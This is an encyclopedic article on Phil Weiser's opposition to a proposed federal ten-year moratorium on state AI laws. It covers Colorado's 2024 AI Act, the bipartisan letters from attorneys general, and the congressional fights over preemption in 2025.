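# Phil Weiser's opposition to a federal moratorium on state AI laws

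## Weiser and Colorado's AI law before the moratorium, 2024 to May 2025

Phil Weiser, a Democrat, is Colorado's attorney general and, since November 2026, its governor-elect. In 2025 he helped lead the opposition to the moratorium, a proposal in Congress to bar states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate artificial intelligence. He and 39 other attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing it on May 16, 2025, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress not to prohibit* (2025). Weiser was an unlikely defender of state AI laws, because he wanted Congress to pass a national law and had spent the previous year criticising his own state's. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, he argued that when a state adopts a problematic law, the answer is to improve that law and leave other states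 free to protect their consumers.

Before he became Colorado's attorney general in January 2019, Weiser was a professor of telecommunications and technology law at the University of Colorado, then dean of its law school, and he advised the Obama White House on technology and innovation. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who enforces its consumer protection laws and can sue both companies and the federal government. Much of that work relies on general laws, such as bans on fraud or discrimination, that apply whether or not the offender used AI.

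Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Companies that want preemption usually cite the patchwork of differing state rules that a nationwide business must meet. Ordinarily, Congress writes a federal rule and the states lose the power to write a different one. The moratorium would have taken away the states' power without creating a federal AI rule, and much of Weiser's argument relied on that difference. He never denied that the patchwork was a problem, and had called it one a year earlier when discussing Colorado.

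### What the Colorado AI Act required

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, on May 17, 2024. Its main requirements were to take effect on February 1, 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the state replaced the Act in May 2026.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as any use of AI that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as age, disability, race or religion. It classed a system as "high-risk" if the system made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one that materially affected whether, or on what terms, a person got education, work, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help.

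The Act required both developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their own business, to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is a developer, and a supermarket chain that hires with it is a deployer. The law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it completed a list of steps, but the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. Developers had to give deployers documentation on the system's training data, limitations and testing, publish a summary of their high-risk systems, and tell the attorney general about discrimination risks within 90 days of learning of them.

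Deployers had more obligations. They had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. The assessment was a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination. Deployers also had to tell people beforehand that AI would play a part in a decision about them. If the decision went against them, they were entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

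According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and he would also write its detailed rules. Private citizens could not sue under it. How the Act worked in practice therefore depended largely on Weiser, and Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Law Catapults AG Weiser to National Policy Influence* (2024) predicted that technology companies, consumer advocates and fellow officials would all put pressure on him.

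### Support, neutrality and a promise to revise

The legislature passed the bill in four weeks, from its introduction on April 10, 2024 to the final votes on May 8, the last day of the session. Weiser's office was among several groups that asked senators to amend the bill at its first hearing, on April 24, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. At a House committee hearing on May 4, the office's witness took a neutral position, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024). The state's main union federation and the Denver chamber of commerce testified against the bill at that hearing.

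The day before Polis signed the bill, Axios published *Colorado attorney general backs AI bill that governor may veto* (2024). Weiser may well have wanted the governor to sign while still thinking that the text needed work, as his office had told the Senate. But neutral testimony twelve days earlier and a public promise of revision four weeks later make it unlikely that he endorsed the particular duties in the Act. Polis signed "with reservations", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and asked industry to help fine-tune the law before it took effect.

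About 200 technology executives and investors complained to the state within weeks. One of them, the investor Dan Caruso, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that a grocery store with AI in its checkout scanners might face new reporting duties even if it had nothing to do with the AI inside. The Act's limit to consequential decisions makes that example doubtful, but it gives an idea of how widely businesses feared the law would reach. On June 13 Weiser, Polis and the bill's author, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, answered with an open letter that promised changes in five areas:

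- narrowing the definition of AI to the most high-risk systems, in line with federal measures and other states' frameworks;
- regulating the developers of those systems, and not the smaller companies that use AI inside software they buy from others;
- replacing "proactive disclosure" with traditional enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact;
- making clear that a consumer's right of appeal means a complaint to the attorney general, with the Colorado Civil Rights Commission also open to discrimination cases;
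- looking for other ways to make the state welcoming to new technology, especially to early-stage companies.

These were large changes. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that they would "completely neuter the law", and he objected that the officials had announced them before a task force with labour and consumer members had even met. He had a point on the third and fourth items. The Act gave rejected applicants an explanation and an appeal to the company that rejected them, while the letter's approach let them complain to a state office, which might not investigate. Enforcement after the fact also requires somebody to notice the harm, and people who do not know that software ranked them have little reason to complain. Unions and consumer groups later defended the advance notices and impact assessments in a public interest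 coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry trade group, responded to the June letter by calling for the law's repeal, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* (2024).

Near the end of the letter, in the passage most important to the later fight over the moratorium, the three officials conceded that a state-by-state patchwork hampers the technology industry. They wanted Colorado's law to show Congress that states were interested in a national framework, and said they did not want to create one of fifty separate frameworks. They were also willing to delay the Act so that it could match what other states did.

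Rodriguez had worked with Connecticut legislators on common language, hoping to start a national standard. But Fortune (2024) reported that of seven state bills against AI discrimination in consequential decisions, only Colorado's had passed by late May.

### The harm principle and the danger of going it alone

Weiser gave his fullest account of his thinking on September 17, 2024, at a conference on state privacy law. In *Developing a True North for Regulating AI* (Weiser 2024), he contrasted two attitudes to new technology. Under the precautionary principle, which he associated with the European Union, uncertainty about a technology's effects is a reason for caution and even severe limits. Under the "harm principle", which he called the American tradition, regulators ask whether the harm exceeds the benefits and tailor their rules to actual harms. His model was a 2011 guidance document on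 nanotechnology, in which Obama administration officials called for decisions based on the best scientific evidence and rules flexible enough to change as that evidence changed.

From this he drew several tests for an AI law. Can legislators define AI without regulating software in general? Do they need special rules, or do generally applicable laws already cover the harm? Are large incumbents pushing for rules they can easily meet but new entrants cannot? If a single state acts, will it drive the technology out, or raise costs because its rules differ from those elsewhere?

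By Weiser's account, the Act did poorly on the first and last of these. On the second, he supported the goal of preventing discrimination but called it an open question whether the state should require disclosure in advance or review decisions afterwards. He noted that discrimination law more commonly relies on review afterwards, and said the state should not require disclosure if it costs more than it is worth to consumers.

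Weiser did accept imposing obligations in advance where the risk is material. One of his examples was a possible rule requiring a doctor to decide on any diagnosis an AI system suggests. He also thought it reasonable to ask developers to assess the risks of the uses they intend for their products. He was more wary of broad duties on deployers, because so much ordinary software contains AI that such duties could reach almost every business and public body.

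One of Weiser's examples fits badly with that division. He described how the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning model to look for childcare benefit fraud, with no human oversight or risk assessment. They wrongly accused as many as 26,000 parents, and the state took over a thousand children into foster care. The tax authorities were deployers, and the failure he described was largely in how they used the system. Any review after the fact came too late to prevent the harm to those families. Weiser presented the case as a warning to governments that use AI, and he did not extend it to private companies that decide on jobs or loans.

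Weiser warned most about Colorado "trying to go at it alone". In his worst case, the Act would be out of step with other states and would chill innovation in Colorado. In the best case, either Congress would create an effective framework or the states would coordinate their own laws. He had some reason to hope that states could coordinate, because they had worked together on privacy. In the 1990s the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, first relied on internet companies to keep the promises in their privacy policies, then concluded that the country needed a broader law. Congress never passed one, so states did. Colorado adopted its Privacy Act in 2021, and Weiser's office worked with other attorneys general so that a company complying with one state's law would not violate another's.

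Legislators from other states who met in Louisville that summer were also looking to the Act as a model, according to Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight*. Colorado's governor and attorney general had already promised to overhaul the law.

### The request for a delay

By the spring of 2025 the overhaul had produced one bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025). It would have amended the Act, in part by redefining algorithmic discrimination as a use of AI that results in a violation of applicable law. On May 5, with only days left in the session, Weiser told the Senate committee handling it that the bill as introduced did not solve the problem. He wanted legislators to postpone the Act for a year if they could not fix the bill in time.

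In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) made his first specific complaint that AI is hard to tell apart from other software, since more and more software, and even what people call data analytics, uses AI. The Act's wording partly supports him. It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. It exempts a list of everyday tools, including calculators, databases and spreadsheets, unless the tool is a substantial factor in a consequential decision. An employer who scores applicants in a spreadsheet would therefore have to work out whether the formula "infers" anything. The coalition of unions and consumer groups liked the broad definition because a company cannot escape it by calling its AI something else.

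His second complaint was about the cost of impact assessments to deployers, many of whom he thought were unprepared for them. He suggested that deployers might start by just disclosing that they use AI in consequential decisions, and that developers should do any assessments because they design products for expected uses. This brought him slightly closer to the Act's defenders, since in June 2024 he had signed a letter that proposed dropping proactive disclosure. The argument for requiring assessments from deployers too is that they can introduce bias the developer never saw, for instance by customising a system with their own records. The Act's drafters seem to have had this in mind, because they exempted deployers with fewer than fifty employees from the assessments only if those firms did not train the system on their own data and kept to its intended uses.

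Weiser's third complaint concerned small developers, which that exemption did not help. Even if only developers had to do assessments, he wanted the state to exempt startups. He named companies that qualify for a Colorado tax credit, which is limited to those no more than five years old with at most $10 million in capital raised and $5 million in revenue. He noted that the Colorado Privacy Act already gave young companies room to grow before they took on such burdens.

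Weiser also worried about the "massive enforcement challenge" his department would face, because as the law's only enforcer it would have to police every kind of organisation that adopts AI.

Weiser still thought states should have a role in regulating AI. He told the committee that national leadership would be ideal, but that Congress had failed to provide it on data privacy, on social media and now on AI. He called state action a "second best strategy" and said that without it nobody would seriously discuss the questions. He was asking Colorado for more time to write a better law.

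On the same day, Weiser joined Polis, Denver mayor Mike Johnston and other officials in a public letter asking the legislature to delay the Act until January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State*. The session ended without a delay or an amendment, so when Weiser wrote to Congress eleven days after his testimony, the Act Polis had signed was still due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

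## The ten-year moratorium and the letter of 40 attorneys general, May to July 2025

On May 11, 2025, six days after Weiser asked Colorado's legislators for more time, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a plan that would have suspended the Colorado AI Act. The text would have barred states from enforcing any law "regulating" AI for ten years, according to *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The committee approved the text on May 14.

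The moratorium was part of H.R. 1, the budget reconciliation bill that contained President Trump's tax and spending plans. The Senate can pass a reconciliation bill by simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions with no budget effect or only an incidental one. The House put the moratorium in a section giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI, and supporters cited that money as its link to the budget.

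### What the House passed

The House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The House version would have let state and local governments pass laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce, but would have barred them from enforcing any such law for ten years.

The moratorium defined an AI model as any software that applies AI, through statistics, machine learning or other computation, to turn given inputs into outputs. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. The broadest definition, that of an automated decision system, covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, to materially influence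 or replace a human decision. Because this includes data analytics, a fairly ordinary program for ranking loan applicants could qualify.

States could still enforce any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. They could also enforce a law that met these conditions:

- its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning so that people can adopt AI more easily;
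- it imposes no substantive requirement on AI, including civil liability, unless federal law imposes the requirement or a generally applicable law imposes it "in the same manner" on other systems with comparable functions;
- it charges no fee or bond, unless the amount is reasonable, cost-based and the same for comparable systems without AI.

The drafters joined the three conditions with the word "and", which caused much of the argument that followed.

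### Three state laws under the moratorium

In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, concluded that the moratorium would let states keep enforcing criminal bans on AI-made sexual images but would block lawsuits by the people shown in them. She acknowledged that her own state's law might survive if a court considered it neutral. Colorado could have made a similar argument because it lets victims sue over intimate images published without consent, whether or not AI made them. The federal Take It Down Act, which Trump signed the same week, covered part of the gap by requiring platforms to remove such images, but removal does not compensate victims.

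According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, House Republicans added the criminal exception between the committee vote and the floor vote, and a committee spokesperson credited the change to talks with consumer protection groups.

The moratorium would probably have made state privacy laws' right to opt out of automated profiling unenforceable. Cantwell listed 17 states with such a right, among them Colorado, Tennessee and Texas. Profiling usually means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's finances, health or behaviour. To survive as part of a general law, the right would have had to apply equally to comparable systems that were neither AI nor automated decision systems. But the bill's definition of an automated decision system covered software that profiles people and issues a score, so almost no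 comparable systems remained. A clerk who assesses a customer by hand does not have to offer an opt-out. The rest of a typical privacy law, such as the right to see or delete one's data, was much more likely to survive, and Cantwell did not expect whole privacy statutes to become unenforceable.

The moratorium's effect on general anti-discrimination laws is hard to determine. Suppose an employer's software rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, and the state sues under an old ban on sex discrimination in hiring. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped draft the moratorium, believed such general laws would remain enforceable. At a hearing on May 21, he told anyone who thought the bill circumvented consumer protection law to "read the freaking bill", according to The Washington Times (2025). IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state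 AI rules* also interprets the exceptions as designed to spare technology-neutral laws, including civil rights laws, but describes the wording as hard to parse.

Others did read the bill and disagreed. *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) collected comments from eight contributors, including Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union. Venzke argued that because of the "and", a law must meet all three conditions to escape the moratorium. A ban on sex discrimination does not exist to speed up the adoption of AI, so it fails the first condition. A court might well reject this reading, because it would leave the clause on generally applicable laws with almost nothing to protect. But the civil rights lawyer Brody (2025) pointed out in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that changing the word to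 "or" would exempt nearly every law, since a law would then only need to avoid charging AI companies a special fee.

The employer could also base an argument on the phrase "comparable functions". A manager reading a stack of CVs does a comparable job, but is not obviously a "system". Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, another of Hendrix's contributors, listed automated screening of thousands of applicants among the things only AI makes possible. If he is right, the hiring tool has no equivalent and the exception may not apply.

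The state would probably have won in the end. Courts hesitate to displace a state's traditional powers unless Congress has made clear that it intends to, and the moratorium's sponsors insisted that they did not. But the state might have had to litigate over the moratorium before any judge considered the discrimination claim.

### The letter of May 16

Weiser led the letter with two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire, and a fellow Democrat, Charity Clark of Vermont. The 40 signers came from 37 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Republicans were attorney general in 15 of the 37 states, including Kansas, Louisiana and Ohio, and in all 13 states that did not sign. The letter was an official policy letter of the National Association of Attorneys General, according to Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State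 AGs Oppose Federal Effort*.

The attorneys general began by objecting that the moratorium would affect hundreds of existing and pending state laws, some of them years old. These included laws on explicit deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls, as well as the profiling opt-outs in broader privacy statutes. Obernolte called part of their case "spurious" in Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025), because the drafters had exempted general consumer protection law. His answer did not address the AI-specific laws, which the moratorium was meant to stop.

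The attorneys general also objected that Congress offered nothing in place of those laws. They wrote that blocking all state action while Congress fails to act "is irresponsible and deprives consumers of reasonable protections", as quoted in KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*.

They then turned to social media, where states had stepped in after watching harm build up for years while the federal government did too little. Skrmetti made the same point more bluntly in Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025), calling state and federal efforts combined "at best, barely enough" to protect consumers from large technology companies. The comparison is good evidence that delay does harm, but weaker evidence that states need laws aimed at AI, because much of their response to social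 media has been litigation, and the sponsors said states could still sue under general law.

Finally, the attorneys general argued that many problems with AI are "unforeseeable today". If a harm had appeared in 2028 and required a new AI rule, states would have had to wait until 2035 to adopt one, unless Congress acted first.

They also conceded that AI raises national security questions that belong to the federal government, agreed that the United States should lead the world in AI, and said they would welcome a federal partnership.

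### Weiser's own objections

Weiser's press statement was harsher than the letter's closing offer. He called the moratorium an "irresponsible amendment", and his office warned that it would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level". That warning was exaggerated, since federal law would still have applied to AI and the moratorium was written to preserve general state law.

Weiser discussed the moratorium more carefully in his September 30, 2025 speech, *Towards Effective AI Governance* (Colorado Attorney General, 2025). He said that, on the most charitable reading, it would have made states legislate on harms, such as unfair denial of credit, instead of on AI in particular. He recommended that approach elsewhere in the speech. He therefore shared much of the sponsors' thinking, but he objected to the ban's length, its loose wording and the way Congress was trying to pass it.

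He thought ten years was far too long. In May he had called it a "huge mistake" to tie states' hands just as people were beginning to understand the technology. Obernolte partly agreed. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he asked at the May 21 hearing, "No one wants this to be 10 years, right?" and said he would love to see it last only months. But the text set no earlier end date and did not require Congress to pass anything in the meantime.

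Lawmakers disagreed about whether a moratorium would have helped Congress act. Obernolte argued that states grow attached to their own frameworks and then obstruct a national one, as he believed they had on privacy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork of state laws is bad for business but thought a moratorium would give Congress even less reason to legislate. Weiser's view is closer to Trahan's, since he holds that state laws keep the issue under discussion in Washington. The history of privacy law does not settle the disagreement, because Congress passed no general privacy law before or after the states acted.

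Weiser also worried that companies might claim immunity for any use of AI, "even under a generally applicable law". The hiring case gives him reasonable support. In the same speech, he had described how large platforms stretch Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, to cover harm from their own algorithms. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, thought that any company facing state enforcement could probably sue to block it, which would have given companies a convenient way to claim immunity. Bullock later looked for court decisions on what "generally applicable" means for AI preemption, and in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) he reported finding none that clarified it much.

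Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who favoured the moratorium, told Hendrix that this worry was overblown. He thought a court would only need to decide whether a law singles out AI, which is much easier than deciding what AI is. That would have been a sensible rule, but the House did not include it in the text. Weiser said only that the language "could potentially" support an immunity claim, and he was right.

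His last complaint was that Congress had rushed the measure and hidden it in a major bill. The AI section was on page 277 of the 1,038-page bill the House passed, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The committee approved the moratorium three days after publishing it. Members debated it at a House hearing on AI regulation a week later, one day before the full House voted.

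### Polis and the case for the moratorium

Governor Polis disagreed with Weiser. His office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that he supported preempting state law "for several years to give Congress time to figure this out". Both men wanted a national law, and Polis was willing to suspend state laws while waiting for Congress to pass one. Weiser would not give up the states' powers for the promise of one, even though the moratorium would have suspended a law he considered unworkable.

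Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published one of the fullest defences of the moratorium, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). They noted that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. Bills in New York and Illinois alone would have put AI developers under two separate sets of reporting and audit rules. Frazier and Thierer argued that the costs of complying with such rules add up quickly, especially for smaller laboratories and startups. Brookman replied that most state AI bills are narrow, so a typical developer might have to comply with few or none of them.

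Frazier and Thierer also answered the complaint that Congress would be removing state rules without replacing them, pointing out that Congress had done so before. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce and put no federal tax in their place. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrode state rules that kept companies out of the market. They argued that the internet grew because Congress held back, while existing law dealt with fraud and other abuses.

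These precedents show that preemption need not come with a new federal code, but they are narrower than the moratorium. A ban on discriminatory internet taxes removes one kind of burden, while the moratorium would have stopped states from applying AI-specific civil rules to nearly any harm. The telecommunications law also left a federal regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, in charge of the industry.

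Their case depends heavily on general state laws remaining in force. They suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its anti-discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems", but automated decision systems were one of the three things the bill barred states from regulating.

### From a ban to a funding condition, and the 99–1 vote

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium to get it past the Byrd rule. His June 5 text replaced the direct ban with a condition on federal broadband money. It also dropped the exception for criminal laws, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium. A June 25 revision renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to $500 million in new funding, which satisfied the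 Senate parliamentarian, the Center for American Progress reported. Cruz's committee called the pause voluntary because a state could keep enforcing its laws by declining the new money. Some Republican senators still worried about their states' broadband grants, and some valued the AI laws their states already had, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium since May. Her state's ELVIS Act protects musicians from unauthorised copies of their voices, and she did not want to lose it before Congress passed a national equivalent. She and Skrmetti, her state's attorney general, appeared at an online press conference against the moratorium with Cantwell and Washington's Democratic attorney general, Nick Brown.

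At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years. It listed laws on child safety and on a person's voice or likeness as exempt, but even exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock thought the ELVIS Act would probably fail that test, because nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They expected the same test to put some general laws at risk, including data protection laws. The compromise only partly addressed Weiser's complaint about the length of the pause, and it gave him more reason to worry about general laws.

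Blackburn withdrew from the compromise within a day. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn told the Senate, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," and said that states had done so. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and early on July 1 the Senate adopted it 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

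The vote margin overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed, and he said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, listed legislators from all 50 states and 17 Republican governors alongside the attorneys general as opponents of the moratorium. Unions, consumer groups and bereaved parents also campaigned against it. Blackburn's argument that states should keep their laws until Congress acts closely matches the letter's, and Skrmetti gave her a direct connection to the letter's leaders. But she said she withdrew because of the risks to children, creators and conservatives, and she did not credit the letter.

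Trump signed H.R. 1 without the moratorium on July 4. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee where the moratorium began, promised to keep working to preempt state AI laws.

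## The state laws he defends and the federal law he would accept, August to November 2025

In a 1932 dissent, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic argument for letting states act before Congress does. Oklahoma required a licence to make and sell ice, and the Court's majority struck the law down. Brandeis would have let it stand, because in a federal system one state can "serve as a laboratory" and test a policy "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states can then copy the policy if it works.

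Weiser used this argument in 2019, soon after he took office. In *Data is King* (2019), a speech on privacy, he said states were acting as "laboratories of democracy" on problems that Washington had not addressed. Four months later, in *Prepared Remarks of Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser at Technology Policy Institute* (2019), he quoted Brandeis. He hoped that Colorado's law on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, would be a model for the federal government.

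On AI he has sounded less enthusiastic. The "second best strategy" of his May 2025 testimony also goes back to the 2019 speeches, where he credited the idea to economists. He ranked a comprehensive federal law first, state laws second and no protection for consumers last, so he could want preemption and still oppose the moratorium, which would have replaced state laws with something close to no protection.

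In *The Foundations of Effective Governance, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, dated August 17, 2025, Weiser said that state regulation of technology can produce incompatible rules and raise costs for products sold nationwide, and that states may lack the capacity to oversee a fast-moving industry. But he found it hard to ask states to wait, because Congress had failed to pass a privacy law despite long-standing bipartisan agreement that the country needed one.

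Brandeis's "without risk" also fits software badly. A developer may find it cheaper to change a product everywhere than to sell a separate version in one state, so a strict state law can affect people who had no vote on it. Observers call this the "California Effect" when California sets the wider standard, according to *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper. The paper's account of privacy law supports about half of the laboratory argument, since the policy spread from state to state but Congress did not take it up. California passed its law in 2018, and by early 2025 at least nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws, most of which also regulated profiling or automated decisions.

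### The Colorado Privacy Act as a model

In his September 30 speech, Weiser offered the Colorado Privacy Act as a model for overseeing AI. The Act starts from the principle that people have a right to see and control their personal data, and Weiser's office has tried to avoid rules tied to current technology. Companies need a person's consent before using sensitive data. A "universal opt-out mechanism" lets people state their preferences through a single system instead of contacting each company.

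When enforcing the Act, the office looks for wilful violations and is lenient with companies that make minor mistakes in good faith. In the first year it also gave companies a "cure period", which is time to comply after the office raises a problem. Weiser argued in 2024 that broad principles make it easier for states' laws to work together. That seems right, since two states can agree on a consumer's rights more easily than on the exact procedure for honouring them.

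Much of this leniency depends on who is attorney general, though, and a successor could enforce the same principles more harshly. The Act is also somewhat at odds with how Weiser wants to divide duties for AI. He cites its risk assessments as proof that assessments need not be complex or costly. But the businesses that decide how to use personal data carry out those assessments, and they are often deployers when they use AI. In May he had told Colorado's senators that many deployers were unprepared for impact assessments.

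Weiser also argued in September that states should regulate a harm regardless of the technology behind it. He asked his audience to imagine an AI tool that helps low-income renters through housing applications, and an older rules-based program that screens applicants using biased historical data. A law aimed at AI would burden the helpful tool and miss the harmful one. He also cited a 2023 case in which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Citigroup to pay $25.9 million for discriminating against Armenian American credit applicants, whom the bank had identified by surname without using AI.

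Colorado's law on intimate images passes this test, but Weiser also cited with approval the state's law on deepfakes of political candidates, which singles out a technique. His rule is probably a preference, with exceptions where the technology creates a harm that older laws do not cover.

### The patchwork and the attack on Colorado's law

Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all called for national standards to replace a 50-state patchwork. Weiser accepts much of their objection. In September he said state action risked "a patchwork quilt of obligations" and cited Colorado's own law as an example of needless cost. Until Congress acts, he wants states to write interoperable laws, meaning that a company can comply with all of them at once.

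Interoperability prevents conflicts between state laws but does much less to limit their number. Utah requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI if a user asks. California passed a law requiring large providers of generative AI to put hidden watermarks in the images, video and audio their systems create. The Colorado AI Act would have required employers to tell job applicants when AI played a part in a decision. A company could obey all three laws, because none forbids what another requires, but it would still have to keep track of each one and pay to comply with it.

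Weiser made the remarks most useful to his critics on August 5, 2025, five weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium. In a keynote with the investor Dan Caruso at Mountain Connect, a conference in Denver, he said of the Colorado AI Act, "This bill is really problematic, it needs to be fixed." Broadband Breakfast also quoted his complaint that the bill had moved so quickly that even he, an expert in the field, "hadn't been read in, or brought in, or engaged". He may have meant only himself, since his office had taken part in the bill's hearings.

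The free-market R Street Institute soon used the "problematic" remark in *Colorado’s AI law sparks regret*, which argues that states should not regulate innovation hastily. The remark does raise the question of whether Weiser's position is consistent. If Colorado can pass an AI law that its own attorney general, a specialist in technology law, considers unworkable, it is unclear why the other 49 states should be trusted to do better.

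In his November letter to Congress, Weiser called for improving bad state laws instead of blocking them all. Wanting to fix some state laws is consistent with opposing a ban on all of them, because a flaw in Colorado's hiring rules is no reason to stop Tennessee from protecting singers' voices. A ten-year ban would have blocked both laws.

But his answer assumes that states fix their mistakes, and Colorado was slow to do so. The legislature did not pass the promised revision in its regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August it only postponed the Act to the middle of 2026. Weiser then decided not to start writing the detailed rules until legislators had another chance to change the law, because the rules might have gone out of date within weeks. The delays meant that companies did not have to comply with a law that Weiser, its enforcer, thought unworkable, but until the legislature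 replaced the Act in May 2026, they were unsure what the law would require of them.

His answer also does little about the patchwork, because fifty well-written laws could still differ. For that problem he relies on Congress.

### The defence bill and two letters

In November 2025 supporters of the moratorium tried again through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress treats it as a bill it must pass, so it attracts proposals that might fail alone. Reuters reported that President Trump asked Congress in the week of November 17 to add a provision blocking state AI laws. Supporters never settled publicly on a text, and Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported in early December that it was still unclear what the wording would have been.

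On November 25 the National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter opposing the plan, signed by the attorneys general of 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. New York, North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire led it. Colorado and five other jurisdictions that had signed the May letter are not on the association's list of signers. Idaho and the Northern Mariana Islands, which had not signed in May, are on the list.

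In the joint letter, the attorneys general repeated much of the case from May but gave more attention to chatbots. They warned of scams, "delusional generative AI outputs" that endanger mental health, and AI tools that engage children inappropriately, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). They also called the states "laboratories of democracy", according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*.

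Weiser sent the same leaders his own letter that day to emphasise some of his colleagues' points and add views from his experience in Colorado. He had recently met parents whose children died by suicide or overdose after using social media and AI chatbot platforms, and he passed on their message to lawmakers, "don't wait". He listed reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm, holding graphic sexual conversations with children or posing as licensed therapists. He repeated his objections to a long and loosely worded ban, and protested against a draft executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from Colorado.

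The attempt to put a moratorium in the defence bill failed within two weeks. On December 2 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that Republicans were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025) reported that the text lawmakers released on December 7 contained no moratorium. Several Republicans had opposed the idea, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who called it "a subsidy to Big Tech". As in July, the opposition was too broad to credit the result to the attorneys general alone.

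### The federal law he would accept

Weiser also wrote in his letter that it would be appropriate for federal law to preempt state regulation if Congress adopted a "robust and protective" framework and let state attorneys general enforce it. Later in the letter, he said the best framework would preempt the states "in most areas". Unlike Polis, he wanted the federal law in place before states were preempted.

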